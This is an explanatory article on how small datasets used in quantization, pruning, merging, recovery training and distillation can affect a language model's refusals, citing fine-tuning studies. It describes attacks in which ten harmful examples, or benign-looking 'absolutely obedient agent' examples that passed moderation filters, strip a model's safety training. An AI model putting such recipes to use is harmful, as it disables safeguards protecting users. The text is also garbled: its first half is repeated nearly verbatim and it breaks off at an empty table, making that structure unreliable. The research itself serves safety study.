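# Calibration sets, merge recipes and distillation data: how small datasets used after training affect a model's safety

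## What happens to a model after training, and where small datasets enter

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train the network on a huge body of text, then turn it into an assistant using example conversations and reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers. This later work includes safety training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones.

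The weights often change again after training. Engineers compress the model so that it runs on cheaper hardware, combine it with other models, or use it to train a smaller one. Many of these steps need an auxiliary dataset, a small collection of text or examples separate from the main training data. It may be no longer than a couple of novels. Few people examine it closely, even though it is used to produce the model that reaches the public.

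### From safety training to a user's device

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is an openly downloadable chat model from Meta with about eight billion weights. After safety training, it is a full-precision model, with 16 bits per weight, and takes up roughly 16 gigabytes. A company might want to run it offline on ordinary laptops.

The company's likeliest move is quantization, which stores the weights, and sometimes the activations (the intermediate values that pass between layers), with fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight the model shrinks to about 4 gigabytes. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, call quantization "an almost inevitable step in modern LLM deployment pipelines". Large models gain even more from it. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, squeezed a model of 175 billion weights to 3 bits and ran it on one graphics card, where the 16-bit version needed five. Plain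 rounding requires no data at all, but it breaks down at low bit counts, so the more accurate methods first run some sample text through the model and measure its internal activity. That sample text is the calibration set. (The name has nothing to do with whether a model's confidence is well calibrated.)

Pruning removes weights, layers or experts (sub-networks that the model uses only for some tokens) that a scoring rule marks as unimportant. Sparsity is the share of weights set to zero. A calibration set helps here too. In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) zeroed half the weights of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. Average accuracy on seven standard tasks fell from 59.7% to 51.1% when they scored weights by size alone, but only to 56.2% when the scores also used calibration text. Their method, Wanda, is now a standard pruning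 method.

Merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned models into one. One team at the company may have tuned a copy of Llama for customer service, and another a copy for arithmetic. Subtracting the original weights from those of a tuned copy gives a task vector, a record of what the tuning changed. A merge adds several task vectors back to the original weights in chosen proportions. The source models, the method and those proportions make up the merge recipe. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes merging as a mainstream part of language model development that free toolkits have made accessible to people without deep expertise.

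Compression usually makes a model less capable, and recovery training, also called healing, is a short training run that restores the lost ability. In *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, a report from the chip maker NVIDIA, Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026) found that quantizing a 49-billion-weight model to a 4-bit format cut its score on a mathematics competition from 46.0% to 32.3%, and that recovery training brought it back to 45.6%.

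The company could instead leave Llama as it is and train a much smaller model to imitate it. In this process, called distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, either its written answers or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. The student did not go through the teacher's safety training, so its response to harmful requests depends on its own starting weights and on what the teacher's outputs happened to contain.

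Developers can combine these steps freely. Xin and colleagues describe models that go through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and merging before quantization, so the version someone runs on a laptop may have been changed several times since the model passed its safety tests.

### Refusals, attacks and over-refusal

Safety behaviour mainly means refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones. A test of the laptop model might use 100 harmful prompts, such as requests for help with a phishing scam, and 100 harmless prompts, some of which merely sound alarming, like "How do I kill a frozen process on my computer?" If the model refuses 94 of the harmful prompts, its refusal rate is 94%. If it also refuses 8 of the harmless ones, those 8 are over-refusals. A model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate but be useless, so the two numbers should be reported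 together.

The attack success rate instead measures the share of harmful prompts with which the model complies, but researchers define compliance differently. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, count every response that contains no refusal phrase. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, have another language model judge each response and count the unsafe ones. In the imaginary test, six prompts got no refusal. Suppose two of the six responses were nonsense. The phrase test gives an attack success rate of 6%, while a competent judge gives 4%. This gap is small for a healthy model but could be large for a badly compressed one, which may produce a lot of nonsense, so an attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

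### Measuring, fitting and training

How much a dataset can change a model depends on how the dataset is used. It can supply measurements for a calculation, serve as the target for fitting a few coefficients, or provide examples that train the weights directly.

Quantization and pruning normally use data only for measurement. GPTQ, the quantization method of Frantar and colleagues, runs the calibration text through the model and records the inputs X that reach each layer. It then looks for rounded weights Ŵ that minimize ‖WX − ŴX‖², where W is the layer's original weights, so that the compressed layer gives nearly the same outputs as the original on this text. It rounds the weights one column at a time and adjusts those not yet rounded to offset the error. Because GPTQ never trains the model to reproduce the calibration text, a page of harmful instructions in that text would not teach the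 model to write more of them.

The text still matters, because X is in the formula. Wanda, for example, scores each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of the input it receives (|w| · ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is a standard norm over the calibration tokens) and deletes the lowest-scoring weights for each output neuron. Suppose a neuron has two weights, 0.2 and 0.5, and one must be deleted. If the calibration text drives the first input at strength 10 and the second at strength 1, the scores are 2.0 and 0.5, so Wanda deletes the larger weight. With text that drives both inputs at strength 1, it deletes the smaller weight. The surviving weights keep their exact values, so the data affects only which weights are deleted. In principle, then, if a calibration set never triggers the activity behind a refusal, the calculation does little to preserve that activity.

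Merging often uses no dataset. Someone picks the coefficients by hand or tries several and keeps the best. In data-aware merging, a dataset sets the coefficients or the importance of individual weights. *AdaMerging* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) merged eight image classifiers by adding each task vector, multiplied by its own coefficient λ, to the base model. It then adjusted the coefficients on unlabelled test images to lower the entropy of the predictions, which makes the merged model more confident in its answers. The simplest version had 8 coefficients, and the version with one for each layer of each task vector had 1,248. Average accuracy was 80.1%, against 69.1% for the best single coefficient shared by all tasks. A poor shared coefficient could do worse than plain averaging of the models. The data therefore sets a modest number of coefficients and can only mix what the source models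 already contain. If one of those models has lost its refusals, the merged model can inherit that loss.

Recovery training and distillation have no such limit. For each example, the training program computes how to change every weight to make the desired output more likely, then adjusts each weight slightly. The content of the examples therefore affects the model directly, whether or not anyone intended it to. In distillation, a teacher model can even pass on traits through data unrelated to those traits.

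The training objective also matters. Xin and colleagues trained the same quantized model in two ways on about 0.3 billion tokens. Ordinary training, which rewards the model for predicting the dataset's text, gave it the same prediction loss as the original model (0.408) but changed its output probabilities. The KL divergence from the original, which is zero for identical predictions, was 0.311. When they instead trained the model to match the original's probabilities, the divergence was 0.004. They conclude that ordinary training was "effectively acting as an additional post-training stage". Someone who uses it to repair rounding errors is therefore fine-tuning the model again, perhaps without knowing it.

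These uses overlap somewhat. Tan and colleagues use a form of quantization that learns its scaling and clipping settings by optimization, so it is closer to fitting merge coefficients than to plain measurement. A tool's label is therefore a rough guide, and readers should check which numbers its dataset can alter.

### How large the datasets are, and who picks them

The standard calibration set for pruning is 128 samples of 2,048 tokens each (262,144 tokens, or about 200,000 words) from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. Frantar and colleagues used the same amount from C4 for quantization in 2022, and Sun and colleagues reused an existing 128-sample C4 set for Wanda to make a fair comparison with an earlier pruning method. In *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?*, Bandari, Yin and colleagues (2024) wrote that existing methods all relied on C4 although nobody had explored whether it was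 the best choice, and they found that it was not. Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) still gave the same 128 samples as the default in *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*.

The choice of calibration data has since become somewhat more varied. *QK-Wanda* (2026), a recent pruning method, doubles the number of samples to 256 but still uses C4. For quantization, *MixFP4* (2026) uses WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with 512 samples of 512 tokens for one method and 1,024 samples of 2,048 tokens for another. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) compares web text, Wikipedia, chat transcripts, and mathematics and programming solutions that the model wrote.

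For recovery training, Xin and colleagues needed between 0.3 and 6 billion tokens, depending on the model. Even the lower figure is more than a thousand times the size of the usual calibration set, and it is small only compared with the original training data.

| Step | Typical dataset size | Usual source | What the data can change | Who normally chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 128 samples of 2,048 tokens; up to 1,024 samples in *MixFP4* | C4 or WikiText, sometimes chat, mathematics or code | Rounding scales, and small shifts in weights that offset rounding errors | Whoever runs the tool, often by keeping its default |
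| Pruning | 128 samples of 2,048 tokens; 256 in *QK-Wanda* | C4 | Which weights become zero; in some methods, also the values of the rest | Whoever runs the tool, often by keeping its default |
| Merging | Often none; otherwise unlabelled samples from each task | The tasks that the merged model should perform | The coefficients, from 8 to 1,248 in AdaMerging | The author of the merge recipe |
| Recovery training | 0.3 to 6 billion tokens in the work of Xin and colleagues | The model's earlier fine-tuning data, answers it generates, or public substitutes | Potentially every weight | The team that compresses the model |
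| Distillation into a smaller model | No common default | Prompts from the developer, answers or probabilities from the teacher | Potentially every weight of the student | The student's developer |

### Why people worry about fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task. It is the one step after safety training whose data already has a reputation for weakening safety, largely because of *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave each model 330 harmful requests, had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5, and defined the harmfulness rate as the share of answers that scored 5. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main chat models, on ten harmful examples raised its rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than 20 US cents. The same treatment raised the rate for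 the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 from 0.3% to 50.0% in five updates to its weights.

OpenAI screened uploaded fine-tuning data at the time, but its filter let through all 100 harmful examples in the largest version of the attack. Qi and colleagues then wrote ten examples with no harmful content, in which the model took on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent" and carried out innocent instructions. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged these examples, and fine-tuning on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%.

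Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe when no attacker is involved, and this finding is the most relevant to calibration sets and recovery data. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both models on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Alpaca is itself a product of distillation, since an earlier OpenAI model generated its answers.

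These models are now old, and safety training has changed since 2023. But Guo and colleagues found a stronger effect in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model in the laptop example above. They trained all the model's weights on 100 randomly chosen Alpaca examples for five passes, and the attack success rate on a benchmark of harmful requests rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. For Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, a model of similar size, it rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. Choosing examples that conflicted least with safety training reduced the effect on Llama, but the rate still reached 52.7% with one selection method and 66.7% with another.

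I would not read 75.4% as what happens whenever someone fine-tunes a model.

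## What happens to a model after training, and where small datasets enter

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train the model on a huge body of text, then turn it into an assistant using example conversations and reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers. This later work includes safety training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones.

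After training, engineers often change a model's weights by compressing it to run on cheaper hardware or combining it with other models. They may also use it to train a smaller model. Many of these steps need an auxiliary dataset, a small collection of text or examples separate from the main training data. This dataset may be no longer than a couple of novels, and few people look at it closely.

### From safety training to a user's device

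Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, is an openly downloadable chat model from Meta with about eight billion weights. After safety training, it is a full-precision model with 16 bits per weight and takes up roughly 16 gigabytes. A company might want to run it offline on ordinary laptops.

The company's likeliest move is quantization, which stores the weights, and sometimes the activations (the intermediate values that pass between layers), with fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight the model shrinks to about 4 gigabytes. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, call quantization "an almost inevitable step in modern LLM deployment pipelines". Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, squeezed a model of 175 billion weights to 3 bits and ran it on one graphics card, where the 16-bit version needed five. Plain rounding requires no data at all, but it breaks down at low bit counts,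 so the more accurate methods first run some sample text through the model and measure its internal activity. That sample text is the calibration set. (The name has nothing to do with whether a model's confidence is well calibrated.)

Pruning scores a model's weights, layers or experts (sub-networks that the model uses only for some tokens) by importance and removes the lowest-scoring ones. Sparsity is the share of weights that pruning sets to zero. A calibration set helps here too. In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) zeroed half the weights of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. Average accuracy on seven standard tasks fell from 59.7% to 51.1% when they scored weights by size alone, but only to 56.2% when the scores also took account of calibration text. Their calibration-based method, Wanda, is now among the most widely used pruning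 methods.

Merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned models into one. Perhaps one team at the company has tuned a copy of Llama for customer service and another has tuned one for arithmetic. Subtracting the original weights from a tuned copy gives a task vector, a record of what the tuning changed, and a merge can add several task vectors back to the original in chosen proportions. The source models, the method and those proportions make up the merge recipe. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes merging as a mainstream part of language model development that dedicated toolkits have made accessible to people without deep expertise.

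Compression usually makes a model less capable, and a short training run, called recovery training or healing, restores the lost ability. Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026) give an example from the chip maker NVIDIA in *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*. Quantizing a 49-billion-weight model to a 4-bit format lowered its score on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition from 46.0% to 32.3%, and recovery training raised it to 45.6%.

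The company could also leave Llama as it is and train a much smaller model to imitate it. In this process, called distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, which can be either its written answers or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. The student does not go through the teacher's safety training, so its response to harmful requests depends on its own starting weights and on what the teacher's outputs happened to include.

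Developers can combine these steps freely. Xin and colleagues describe models that go through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and merging before quantization, so the version on a laptop may have been changed several times since the model passed its safety tests.

### Refusals, attacks and over-refusal

Safety behaviour means what a model does when safety is at stake, mainly refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones. A test of the laptop model might use 100 harmful prompts, such as requests for help with a phishing scam, and 100 harmless prompts, some of which merely sound alarming, like "How do I kill a frozen process on my computer?" If the model refuses 94 of the harmful prompts, its refusal rate is 94%. If it also refuses 8 of the harmless ones, those 8 are over-refusals. Both numbers should be reported together, because a model that refused everything would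 have a perfect refusal rate but be useless.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts with which the model complies, but researchers define compliance differently. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts every response that contains no refusal phrase. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses another language model to judge each response and counts the unsafe ones. In the imaginary test, six prompts got no refusal. Suppose two of those six responses were nonsense. The phrase test then gives an attack success rate of 6%, while a competent judge gives 4%. This gap is small for a healthy model but could be large for a badly compressed one, which may produce nonsense more often, so an attack success rate means little unless it is reported with the test used.

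### Measuring, fitting and training

How much a dataset can change a model depends on how it is used. It can supply measurements for a calculation, serve as the target for fitting a few coefficients, or provide examples that train the weights directly.

Quantization and pruning normally use data only for measurement. GPTQ, the method of Frantar and colleagues, runs the calibration text through the model and records the inputs X to each layer. It then looks for rounded weights Ŵ that minimize ‖WX − ŴX‖², where W is the layer's original weights, so that the compressed layer gives nearly the same outputs as the original on this text. It rounds the weights one column at a time and adjusts those not yet rounded to compensate for the error. It never trains the model to reproduce the calibration text, so harmful instructions in the calibration set would not teach the model to write more of them.

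The calibration text still matters because X is in the formula. Wanda, for example, scores each weight as |w| · ‖x‖, the size of the weight times the overall strength of its input across the calibration tokens, and deletes the lowest-scoring weights for each output neuron. Suppose a neuron has two weights, 0.2 and 0.5. If the calibration text drives the first input at strength 10 and the second at strength 1, the scores are 2.0 and 0.5, and Wanda deletes the larger weight. With other text, where both inputs have strength 1, it deletes the smaller weight. The surviving weights keep their exact values, so the calibration data affects only which weights are deleted. In principle, then, if a calibration set never triggers the activity behind a refusal, the calculation does little to preserve that activity.

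Merging often uses no dataset. Someone picks the coefficients by hand, or tries several and keeps the best. In data-aware merging, a dataset sets the coefficients or the importance of individual weights. *AdaMerging* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) merged image classifiers for eight tasks by multiplying each task vector by its own coefficient and adding the results to the base model. It then adjusted the coefficients on unlabelled test images to lower the entropy of the predictions, which makes the merged model more confident in its answers. The simplest version had 8 coefficients, and the version with separate coefficients for each layer had 1,248. Average accuracy was 80.1%, against 69.1% for adding the task vectors with the best shared coefficient. A poor shared coefficient could do worse than averaging the models. The data therefore sets a modest number of coefficients, which can only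 mix what the source models already contain. If one of those models no longer refuses harmful requests, the merged model may not refuse them either.

Recovery training and distillation have no such limit. For each batch of examples, the training program computes how to change every trainable weight to make the desired output more likely, then adjusts each one slightly. The content of the examples therefore affects the model directly, whether or not anyone intended it to. A teacher model can even pass on traits through data unrelated to them.

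The training objective also affects how closely a quantized model matches the original. Xin and colleagues trained the same quantized model in two ways on about 0.3 billion tokens. Ordinary training, in which the model learns to predict the dataset's text, left it with the same prediction loss as the original, 0.408, but changed its output probabilities. Their KL divergence from the original's, which is zero for identical predictions, was 0.311. When the model was instead trained to match the original's probabilities, the divergence was 0.004. They conclude that ordinary training was "effectively acting as an additional post-training stage". Someone who uses it to repair rounding errors is also fine-tuning the model again, perhaps without knowing it.

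These uses overlap somewhat. Tan and colleagues use a form of quantization that learns its scaling and clipping settings by optimization, which is closer to fitting merge coefficients than to plain measurement. A tool's label is therefore a rough guide, and it is worth checking which numbers its dataset can change.

### How large the datasets are, and who picks them

The standard calibration set for pruning is 128 samples of 2,048 tokens from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, for a total of 262,144 tokens, or about 200,000 words. Frantar and colleagues used the same amount from the same corpus for quantization in 2022. Sun and colleagues reused an existing 128-sample C4 set for Wanda so that their comparison with an earlier pruning method would be fair. In *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?*, Bandari, Yin and colleagues (2024) wrote that all existing methods relied on C4 and that nobody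 had explored whether it was the best choice, and they found that it was not. Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) still gave the same 128 samples as the default in *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*.

Practice now varies more. *QK-Wanda* (2026), which presents a pruning method, still uses C4 but doubles the number of samples to 256. For quantization, *MixFP4* (2026) uses WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with 512 samples of 512 tokens for one method and 1,024 samples of 2,048 tokens for another. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) compares web text, Wikipedia, chat transcripts, and mathematics and programming solutions that the model itself had written.

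Recovery training uses far more data than calibration. Xin and colleagues needed 0.3 billion to 6 billion tokens, depending on the model. Even the lower figure is more than a thousand times the size of the usual calibration set, and it is small only compared with the original training data.

| Step | Typical dataset size | Usual source | What the data can change | Who normally chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
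| Quantization | 128 samples of 2,048 tokens; up to 1,024 samples in *MixFP4* | C4 or WikiText, sometimes chat, mathematics or code | Rounding scales, and shifts in weights that offset rounding errors | Whoever runs the tool, often by keeping a default |
| Pruning | 128 samples of 2,048 tokens; 256 in *QK-Wanda* | C4 | Which weights become zero; in some methods, also the values of the rest | Whoever runs the tool, often by keeping a default |
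| Merging | Often none; otherwise unlabelled samples from each task | The tasks that the merged model should perform | The coefficients, from 8 to 1,248 in AdaMerging | The author of the merge recipe |
| Recovery training | 0.3 to 6 billion tokens in the work of Xin and colleagues | The model's earlier fine-tuning data, answers it generates, or public substitutes | Potentially every weight | The team that compresses the model |
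| Distillation into a smaller model | No common default | Prompts from the developer, answers or probabilities from the teacher | Potentially every weight of the student | The student's developer |

### Why people worry about fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task. Fine-tuning data already has a reputation for making models less safe, and much of that reputation comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). They gave each model 330 harmful requests, had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5, and defined the harmfulness rate as the share of answers that scored 5. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main chat models, on ten harmful examples raised its rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than 20 US cents. The same fine-tuning raised the rate for the 7-billion-weight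 chat version of Llama 2 from 0.3% to 50.0% in five updates to its weights.

OpenAI screened uploaded fine-tuning data at the time, but its filter let through all 100 harmful examples in the largest version of the attack. Qi and colleagues then wrote ten examples with no openly harmful content, in which the model took on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent" and carried out innocent instructions. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged these examples. Fine-tuning on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate, measured under the same identity, from 0% to 87.3%.

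The finding most relevant to calibration sets and recovery data is that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when no one intends harm. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama 2's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Alpaca is a product of distillation, since an earlier OpenAI model wrote its answers.

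Guo and colleagues found a stronger effect in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the one from the laptop example above. They picked 100 Alpaca examples at random and trained all the model's weights on them for five passes. The attack success rate on a benchmark of harmful requests rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Choosing examples that conflicted least with safety training reduced the damage, but the rate was still 52.7% with one selection method and 66.7% with another.

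The training in that experiment was rough, and not every fine-tuning run will produce a rate of 75.4%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped from 68.6% to 55.0%, which a careful engineer would have noticed. Guo and colleagues also tried LoRA, a very common technique that needs less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. With LoRA, the same 100 examples left the attack success rate at 2.4%, below its starting point. With 5,000 examples, the rate reached 44.8%, while the MMLU score fell only about three points. The 5,000-example result is arguably more troubling, because an engineer relying on the usual test of ability could easily miss the problem.

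Other recent results differ on how much benign data harms safety. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 with LoRA on clean Alpaca data and measured a harmful score of only 3.1%, compared with 40.4% when 5% of the examples were harmful. Wang and colleagues also describe the damage from ordinary benign data as comparatively modest in their experiments. *RefusalGuard* (2026), however, reports substantial losses of safety in two models after LoRA training on school mathematics problems. Harmful examples therefore do damage reliably, while the effect of benign ones varies with the model, the data and the training settings. Repair can also take few examples. Ten safety examples brought the models that Guo and colleagues had damaged with 100 benign ones back to an attack success rate of 0%.

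Frantar and colleagues did not expect calibration data to have as much power as fine-tuning data. In their ethics statement, they pointed out that GPTQ "only uses a tiny amount of randomly-chosen data for calibration", and they foresaw no significant ethical implications from the technique itself, though they called for study of its effect on bias. The fine-tuning results partly undercut this reasoning, because they show that a dataset can be tiny (ten examples) or random (the 100 used by Guo and colleagues) and still affect safety. Calibration data does differ in that it is used to measure the model, not to train it, but the choice of data can still matter a great deal. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, replacing Wikipedia text with worked mathematics in the calibration set raised a 3-bit model's accuracy from 28% to 65%. This result is about ability, so it doesn't show whether refusals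 are as sensitive.

Fu and colleagues observe that most pruning research checks perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, and accuracy on some standard tasks. A model could stop refusing many harmful requests and still do well on both, so the change might go unnoticed.

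## Choosing text for quantization

Quantization rounds every weight to one of a limited set of values, which introduces a small error in almost every weight. Calibration text helps determine where these errors fall, but it cannot prevent them.

### Rounding to a grid

A 4-bit weight can take at most 16 values. Most tools split a layer's weights into groups, often of 128, and give each group its own scale, the distance between neighbouring allowed values. *Fair-GPTQ* (Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin, 2025) sets the scale by dividing the largest absolute weight in the group by 7. If the largest weight is 0.70, the allowed values are 0.10 apart. A weight of 0.23 is 2.3 steps from zero, which the tool rounds to 2 and stores. When the model runs, it multiplies 2 by the scale and gets 0.20, an error of 0.03.

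Plain rounding uses only the steps described so far, so it needs no text. NF4, a popular 4-bit format that packs its 16 values more densely where most weights lie, needs none either. Quantizing without text is often good enough for mild compression. In *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs*, Paglieri, Dash and colleagues (2024) rounded both the weights and the activations of several models to 8 bits without a calibration set, and only OPT 6.7B, an old model from Meta, got noticeably worse.

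Plain rounding fails badly when both weights and activations are quantized to 4 bits. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025; PTQ is post-training quantization) reports that rounding raised the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B from 7.2 at full precision to 118 (lower is better). GPTQ, which uses calibration text, still gave a perplexity of 61, so calibration text cannot make up for a format that is too coarse for the method.

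### What GPTQ and AWQ take from the text

A layer computes each output by multiplying inputs by weights and adding the results. If a weight is off by e and its input is x, the output is off by e·x, so a weight error has little effect when the input is small. For one output neuron with a list of weight errors **e**, GPTQ minimizes the squared error **e**ᵀ(XXᵀ)**e**.

XXᵀ is a table with one row and one column for each input to the layer. The entries on its diagonal record how strongly the text drives each input, and the other entries record how far two inputs rise and fall together. For many of the layers in Llama 3.1 8B the table has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. It is all that GPTQ keeps of the calibration text when it rounds a layer. In the notation of Proskurina and colleagues, the procedure runs as follows:

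1. Run the calibration text through the model and compute H = 2XXᵀ for the layer.
2. Invert H.
3. Round the first column of weights, meaning all those that multiply the first input.
4. For each weight w that was just rounded, divide its error, w − round(w), by that weight's diagonal entry in H⁻¹. Multiply the result by the other entries in the same row of H⁻¹ and subtract the products from the neuron's remaining weights.
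5. Go on to the next column, until every weight is on the grid.

Step 4 is the compensation, and it depends on the text in a way that is easy to miss. Suppose two inputs are nearly always equal on the calibration text. GPTQ rounds the first weight up by 0.03, then lowers the second by about 0.03, and the two changes cancel. Now take a kind of text that the calibration set lacked, on which the first input is 10 and the second is −10. The output is off by 0.6, twice the error that GPTQ would have left by not compensating at all. (The second weight still needs rounding, which adds its own error.)

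AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) skips the compensation. It relies on an identity that Wee and colleagues write as WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X). Multiplying the weights by T and the inputs by its inverse leaves the output unchanged until rounding begins. In AWQ, T consists of one number per input channel. AWQ measures the average size of each input on the calibration text and scales the weights up more where the inputs are larger. It tries several strengths of this scaling and keeps the one with the smallest output error on that text.

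Multiplying the earlier weight of 0.23 by 2 gives 0.46, which rounds to 0.50 on the same grid. Because the input is now half as large, this works like a weight of 0.25. The error drops from 0.03 to 0.02, and the largest possible error from 0.05 to 0.025. But if a scaled weight exceeds the largest one in its group, the grid gets coarser for all 128 weights in the group.

### How a different text changes the rounding

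Suppose two weights, 0.21 and 0.35, share a grid, and the quantization tool can choose between two spacings. Rounding A uses grid points 0.10 apart, so the weights become 0.20 and 0.40, with errors of 0.01 and 0.05. Rounding B uses points 0.09 apart, so the weights become 0.18 and 0.36, with errors of 0.03 and 0.01. Standard GPTQ sets the spacing from the largest weight, but tools that also tune the clipping of large weights do choose between spacings like these.

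If the two inputs are uncorrelated, the cost is each squared error times the mean square of its input. On ordinary text, let those mean squares be 100 and 1:

- Rounding A costs 0.01² × 100 + 0.05² × 1 = 0.0125.
- Rounding B costs 0.03² × 100 + 0.01² × 1 = 0.0901.

The tool picks A. Suppose that the second input is much larger on refusal dialogues, with a mean square of 81. On those dialogues, the error is 0.2125 for A and 0.0981 for B, so a tool calibrated on them would pick B.

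Mixing the two texts might not change the choice. Rounding A and rounding B produce equal error when the second mean square reaches about 33, which takes a calibration set with roughly 40% refusal dialogues. With 10%, the mean square is only 9 and the tool still picks A. Rounding B also produces seven times as much error as rounding A on ordinary text. These figures are invented, and a real layer involves a great many such choices. A handful of refusals would change some of them, while others would never change.

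### What limits the influence of the text

The number of bits matters most. With the scale rule above, an 8-bit grid has 127 steps from zero to the largest weight, compared with 7 for a 4-bit grid, so the errors are about 18 times smaller and it hardly matters where they fall. Paglieri and colleagues found this with SmoothQuant, a method that quantizes weights and activations to 8 bits. The texts they compared all gave accuracies within the standard error of one another, even for OPT 6.7B.

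Because XXᵀ averages over the calibration tokens, it also gives rare patterns little weight. In a calibration set of the usual size, a few hundred tokens of refusals barely change it unless they produce very large activations in some input channel.

Finally, a small change inside the model often leaves its decision unchanged. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) prove a simple version of this in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, for a model that scores a fixed list of options. If quantization shifts every score by less than half the gap between the top two, the top option stays on top. If the top two scores are 5 and 1, each can move by almost 2 without changing the decision, but if they are 3.1 and 3.0, a shift of 0.06 in each can change it. A written refusal involves a longer chain of choices, but the same reasoning suggests that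 a poor choice of calibration text is fairly unlikely to change how the model responds to blatantly harmful requests, and that any effect would appear on borderline ones.

### The dispute over capability

The developers of early compression methods generally considered them robust to the choice of calibration text. Williams and Aletras (2023) tested this assumption in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*. They drew ten calibration sets from each of five sources: three pre-training datasets (C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb), news articles and Wikipedia. They used each set to compress nine models with two quantization and two pruning methods, then tested the resulting 1,800 models on 11 tasks.

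The study reported substantial variation, but most of it came from pruning. With GPTQ at 4 bits, a model's average accuracy differed by at most about half a point between calibration sources. The 7-billion-weight version of Vicuna, a chat model, scored 64.3% before quantization, 63.2% after calibration on RedPajama and 62.7% after calibration on news. Across different samples from the same source, accuracy usually had a standard deviation of 0.2 or 0.3 points. The choice of 128 samples can therefore matter almost as much as the choice of source.

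Paglieri and colleagues tested much more extreme calibration sets, including random punctuation marks and the same 2,009 sentences in a wide range of languages. They quantized six models with GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant. OPT 6.7B performed markedly worse when calibrated on punctuation or on most languages that do not use the Latin alphabet, while Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Command-R 35B hardly changed. Even calibrating on the test's own questions and answers brought no significant gain.

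The proposed explanation is outliers, the few activations that are far larger than the rest. OPT has extreme outliers, and their pattern varies with the language of the text. The newer models have milder outliers, and their pattern is much the same in every language, so the tool can identify the strong inputs well enough even from a poor text.

The two papers disagree less than their abstracts suggest. For 4-bit quantization with normal English text, both found small effects on average accuracy. However, both papers are now dated, and their short English tests of common sense and simple science are lenient. In *Preserving LLM Capabilities Through Calibration Data Curation*, He, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested harder abilities, including mathematics and programming. They concluded that the quality of a calibration set depends more fundamentally on how representative and varied its activations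 are. This is consistent with how GPTQ works, because it uses the activations a text produces and does not use the text's topic directly.

*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* supports the same conclusion, since it found that worked mathematics did better than Wikipedia. However, it found this at 3 bits, where the grid is more than twice as coarse as at 4 bits under the scale rule above.

### Answering or declining to answer

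Of these studies, Yang and colleagues' comes closest to testing refusals. They used SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading questions that includes some the accompanying passage does not answer. For each question, they compared a model's scores for "answerable" and "unanswerable", before and after 4-bit quantization with GPTQ. They tested eight models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights. In the GPTQ comparison, they changed only the calibration text.

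| Calibration text | Same choice as the original model | Shift in the share of questions treated as answerable |
|---|---|---|
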